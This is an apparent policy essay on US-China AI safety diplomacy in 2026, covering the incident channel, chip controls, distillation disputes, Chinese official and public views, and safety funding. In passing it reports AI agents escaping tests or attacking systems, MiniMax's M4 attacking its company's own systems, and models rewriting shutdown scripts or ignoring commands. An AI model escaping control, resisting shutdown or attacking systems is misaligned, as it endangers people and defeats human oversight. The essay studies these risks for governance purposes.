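If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and began attacking American hospitals, the US government might mistake the attack for an act of the Chinese state. Chinese officials could use the dialogue to explain that it was an accident and help stop it. Bessent says the dialogue should prevent this kind of misunderstanding, according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

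The channel will work only if both sides have people on duty and agree on which incidents justify a call. EconoTimes notes that public statements don't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. China also has no public requirement for companies to report near misses, so Beijing may learn of an escaped agent too late to warn anyone.

Graylin reports a proposal from the Shanghai conference that would fill some of these gaps. The two countries would keep their own laws but agree on names for types of incident, a standard form for reports and thresholds for urgency. The proposal is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding dangerous encounters without having to trust each other's intentions.

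The September list contains no limits on models, no shared tests and nothing about chips. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had recommended such technical talks in the ChinaTalk interview, partly because Chinese companies did far less testing for frontier risks than American ones. But he noted that knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build it.

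Another American aim conflicts more directly with Chinese policy. In May, Bessent said he wanted a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from obtaining powerful models. Chinese companies publish such models for anyone to download, and Xi's first point in Shanghai was a call for more openness.

### Chips and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

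Chinese contacts told Graylin that they most wanted Washington to remove companies such as Alibaba and Tencent from its sanctions and risk lists. They also hoped for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Several argued that American controls make AI less safe, because a developer short of computing power will cut back on testing. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for people who want more chips, and a company could just as well use the extra computing power to build a more capable model.

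However, China doesn't accept every chip it can get. By May, the United States had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. The conditions included giving the US government a share of the sales revenue and testing the chips on American soil. Fudan University, presenting a Chinese view, says this raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May, and in November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders". Beijing seems to want foreign technology only on terms that don't leave it dependent on Washington.

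The United States also accuses Chinese companies of taking its technology through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Before the May summit, a White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly by actors based in China. In September, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

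*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products, and being standard doesn't excuse breaking a contract. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation of US models the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

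### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

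On the same day, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which includes warnings about loss of control. Guo cited the framework a day later in a milder answer, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo called for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control" and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. Guo did not offer to slow Chinese development in either answer.

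Beijing has an obvious reason to be suspicious, because the proposal came from the heads of American companies and a general slowdown could preserve their lead. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China could have tested the Americans' sincerity by naming conditions for a slowdown on both sides, but Guo named none.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed international rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

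Ten days earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that neither China nor the United States had signed. China's absence is weak evidence of its view of safety, because the Call sets no common risk limits and many other countries also stayed out.

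On 16 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI. Mao was answering a question about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, not about the Paris Call, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

### Influence or shared safety rules?

China's actions abroad in 2026 are stronger evidence that it wants influence and technology than that it wants common safety rules. It put its diplomatic effort into an organisation that trains people and spreads AI, and it is by far the strongest AI power among the organisation's known members. Its contacts' first request to Washington was to remove sanctions. Graylin's sources close to the regulators also said that "safety" in practice still mainly means security and control of information, and that proposals about losing control of AI would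 probably get less support than cooperation against criminals and terrorists.

Some evidence supports the other view. Xi raised human control in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen, two of those times with a president who was resisting new rules. China agreed to the incident channel, which could oblige it to admit an embarrassing failure. Several of Graylin's contacts in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the collection, considers Xi's safety remarks groundbreaking and sees a growing network of Chinese institutions that could work with foreign testers.

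China's two aims, safety and influence, are compatible because a country that helps write the safety rules also gains influence. They would conflict if a rule restricted what Chinese companies may build or publish. Such a rule is unlikely soon because China prefers to work mainly through the UN, where nearly 200 governments would have to negotiate it. A small agreement with Washington could come sooner. If China offered to let American testers examine an unreleased Chinese model in exchange for similar access to an American one, that would be much stronger evidence of its commitment to safety than a speech about human control.

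## Is the Chinese government serious about catastrophic AI risk?

A government is serious about catastrophic AI risk if it makes sacrifices to reduce it, such as accepting slower growth or delaying a product. By that standard China isn't serious yet, although some of its leaders probably believe the danger is real.

Outsiders can check what the Chinese government does about catastrophic AI risk, but they can only guess at what its leaders believe, and the two may differ. A minister who fears runaway AI might still approve every model because falling behind the United States seems worse. Another who cares only about censorship might build a licensing system that could later be used to stop a dangerous model.

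| Sign of seriousness | What would count | The nearest thing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Developers of powerful models must test them for catastrophic risks | Registration tests that leave out most of these risks |
| Money and staff | A public budget for safety research and a well-staffed national testing institute | Tests by state-backed bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Tests with consequences | A model that fails on biological weapons or loss of control can't go on sale | Voluntary tests, often with anonymous results |
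| Willingness to delay | Regulators hold back a model because its abilities are dangerous | A delay of about six months for chatbots in 2023 while officials wrote rules |

### The optimistic case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI, has collected encouraging Chinese statements since 2017. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, updated in October 2026, presents them as evidence that China wants to coordinate with other countries. The podcast host Nathan Labenz makes a broader argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, after spending two weeks there in July 2026. The optimists' case goes roughly like this:

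1. China's leaders have repeatedly warned that people could lose control of AI.
2. Scientists who share this fear advise the government.
3. China already requires tests before a public AI service is released.
4. The state has slowed its AI industry before and could do so again.

Therefore, the government takes catastrophic risk seriously and would be a real partner in limiting it.

The first premise is true. Besides Xi's speeches, MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked that people always be able to "press the stop button" on AI.

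But none of the memo's 13 entries describes a binding duty on a developer. The memo also omits the foreign ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering" a month before the update. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies doubts that the leaders are worried about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. But she considers the speech significant because it contained Xi's first known warning about loss of control specific to AI. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks. Lu sees a real shift but asks whether it is "strategic or opportunistic".

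MIRI also provides much of the evidence for the second premise. Zeng Yi, one of the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a conference that summer that self-improving AI could escape control. It isn't publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. Access also doesn't guarantee influence, and Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, judges in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that researchers on frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

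*Chinese AI*, an October 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, supports the third premise. The show's notes describe China's tests for consumer products as stronger than any American requirement. The comparison was fair, but the Chinese tests mostly leave out catastrophic risks.

Of the government's actions, the 2023 delay in chatbot releases is the optimists' best evidence. According to Labenz, Chinese companies that had models ready after ChatGPT appeared could not launch them for about six months. The government can therefore delay releases, and has done so when the industry was in a hurry. But it was writing general rules for chatbots at the time, including rules on political content, so the delay doesn't show that it would hold back a popular model because a test found that the model could help someone make a pathogen.

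### The sceptical case

Sceptics don't need to prove that Chinese leaders are lying. Their argument is about priorities:

1. The government puts growth and catching up with the United States first.
2. Frontier risks appear mainly in voluntary texts.
3. The language of safety also serves political control and diplomacy.

Therefore, the government is unlikely to accept a serious cost to prevent a catastrophe.

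Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, relies mostly on the first premise. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he says Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China won't jeopardise.

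The best reply to this premise is that priorities can change as Chinese models improve. Lu argues that officials saw foundation model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. The government has more reason to worry once Chinese companies could cause a disaster, and MiniMax's M4 has already attacked the company's own systems. Officials may still put growth first, but an accident in China would threaten growth too.

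AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that China put development ahead of frontier safety and had taken little substantive action on risks of global scale. Framework 3.0 is more detailed than earlier texts, but it is still voluntary.

Optimists can answer that binding rules are on the way. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, told DigiChina that she expected more tests of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Labenz mentions a draft cybercrime law that would require monitoring for the mass production of malicious code. Either the expected rules or the draft law could considerably weaken the second premise, but neither binds companies yet.

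Strong evidence supports the third premise. In a September 2026 essay, State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest, SCSP reports. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety.

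McGuire says the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* similarly says Beijing was interested in the earlier dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations.

A government can have several motives at once. Labenz considers it incomplete, rather than wrong, to read "loss of control" as social control alone. TC260's warnings about models that rewrite their shutdown scripts have no obvious use in censorship. The officials who can remove a chatbot for mentioning Taiwan could also remove one that helps users make nerve agents, if they had the right tests.

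The sceptics argue more convincingly that Beijing has not acted seriously on catastrophic risk, though the optimists have a decent case that it believes the risk is real. McGuire's policy advice is harder to accept. He wants much tighter export controls to widen the American lead from what he estimates is eight months to 18 or 24 months. He thinks a weaker China would itself want limits on American models and would be more likely to comply with a deal. However, if fear of falling behind keeps Beijing from showing restraint, a wider gap could also lead Chinese developers to rush and skip tests.

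### What Chinese experts and the public think

Most of the evidence about experts is statements by individuals, which don't show how common their views are. Some experts were worried about advanced AI years before Xi's 2026 speech, so they weren't just repeating it. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about the subject as early as 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Zeng signed two international statements in 2023, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and one on AI risk.

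They may not be typical. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that.

Chinese readers do encounter these ideas. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes how an influential WeChat account summarised an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei the day after it appeared. The account took his warnings seriously and called him "gentle and elegant".

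The Chinese public seems optimistic about AI. In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Yaqiu Wang, who cites these figures, doesn't give the size of the Chinese sample. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) dates the survey to 2025 and says other polls had similar results. Respondents weighed benefits against risks, so someone who expects cheap medicine but also fears a small chance of catastrophe could still choose "benefits".

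A survey of students gives more detail. In April 2024, researchers questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* reports:

- 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent thought the harms could be greater.
- 85 percent supported government regulation of AI.
- 60.7 percent said AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. About 26 percent thought it would be safe regardless.
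- Surveillance was the students' greatest concern about AI, followed by misinformation and existential risk, according to *Survey*, a version of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The students ranked AI below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a threat to humanity. They acknowledged the danger but didn't consider it urgent. The results come from students at two elite universities more than two years ago, before AI agents were breaking into real companies.

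Yaqiu Wang warns against taking Chinese public support for AI at face value, because the state censors criticism and has crushed the independent groups that might organise it. This is a good reason to be cautious about the KPMG comparison. However, the students ranked surveillance as their top concern, which is among the most politically sensitive worries about AI in China, so at least some of them seem to have answered frankly.

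### How much does China spend on AI safety research?

Nobody has published a reliable total for AI safety funding in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found figures for research papers and for charity in general, but none for this funding.

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, so China's output may be about the same or a few times smaller. But the papers may differ greatly in the work they require, from a few weeks of a student's time to a year of expensive experiments.

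Independent AI safety researchers in China appear to have very little funding. Nick Corvino says they have "basically no money" in a ChinaTalk essay summarised by EconoTimes. By one estimate, donors gave Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the estimate has no separate figure for AI safety. Foreign donors can't easily make up the shortfall, because a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner.

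Labenz considers China's lack of a non-profit sector its deepest structural difference from the United States, where a small group can persuade one rich donor to fund an unpopular idea for years. Chinese safety researchers mostly work at universities and need projects that suit an academic career. They can still do good work, but few people in China are free to investigate a powerful company or ministry.

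Company staffing is another clue. ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, opened a global search for 10 safety researchers in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026). Chinese media called its safety department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory (Yicai Global, *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, 2026). Ten is few for one of the country's largest technology companies, though other ByteDance employees may also work on safety.

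### Could a one-party state act faster?

If China's leaders became convinced that a model was about to cause a disaster, they could order cloud companies to switch it off and app stores to remove it, without waiting for a court or a vote. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a hypothetical response in which Beijing shuts the system down, cuts off the internet and detains those responsible. Su likewise thinks that central control over infrastructure and business may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster.

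Labenz found similar confidence among Chinese officials and researchers, and thinks it partly explains why they are comfortable with open-weight models. They believe the state could remove a dangerous model from Chinese platforms and track down a hidden copy by its electricity use. This might work inside China, but it would do nothing about copies in other countries. If someone abroad used one to make a pathogen, the epidemic could still reach China.

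The argument also depends on the leaders being convinced in time, and several features of the Chinese system make that harder.

Chinese ministries have different priorities for AI. SCSP describes the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) as favouring control, and the state planning body (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) as favouring speed. It admits that this division is rough, since MIIT also helped to issue the labelling rules. Xi can settle disputes between ministries, but only once they reach him. Responsibilities are also divided. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, suggests talking to MIIT about industrial applications and the foreign ministry about international governance, and expects the NDRC or the foreign ministry's arms control department to lead a delegation.

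Local officials have strong reasons to promote AI. The State Council's adoption target for agents and smart devices rises from 70 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2030. Cities attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how national leaders also encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure after DeepSeek's success.

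Officials who buy an AI agent to run a city's water pumps may count it towards their adoption target and praise it to their superiors. If the agent then starts to ignore commands, reporting the fault means admitting a failure, so they may try to fix it quietly first. Officials in a democracy have the same temptation, but a journalist or an opposition politician is more likely to expose them.

Critics in China take a greater risk. Yaqiu Wang reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, and suspended her account after she warned that a proposed national digital identity system would expand state control. Scientists can evidently talk about human extinction, as Zeng has done for years, because they aren't accusing anyone when they warn about future superintelligence. But Beijing would need to hear early about a problem with the pumps in a particular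 city, and anyone who raises it is accusing the people who installed them.
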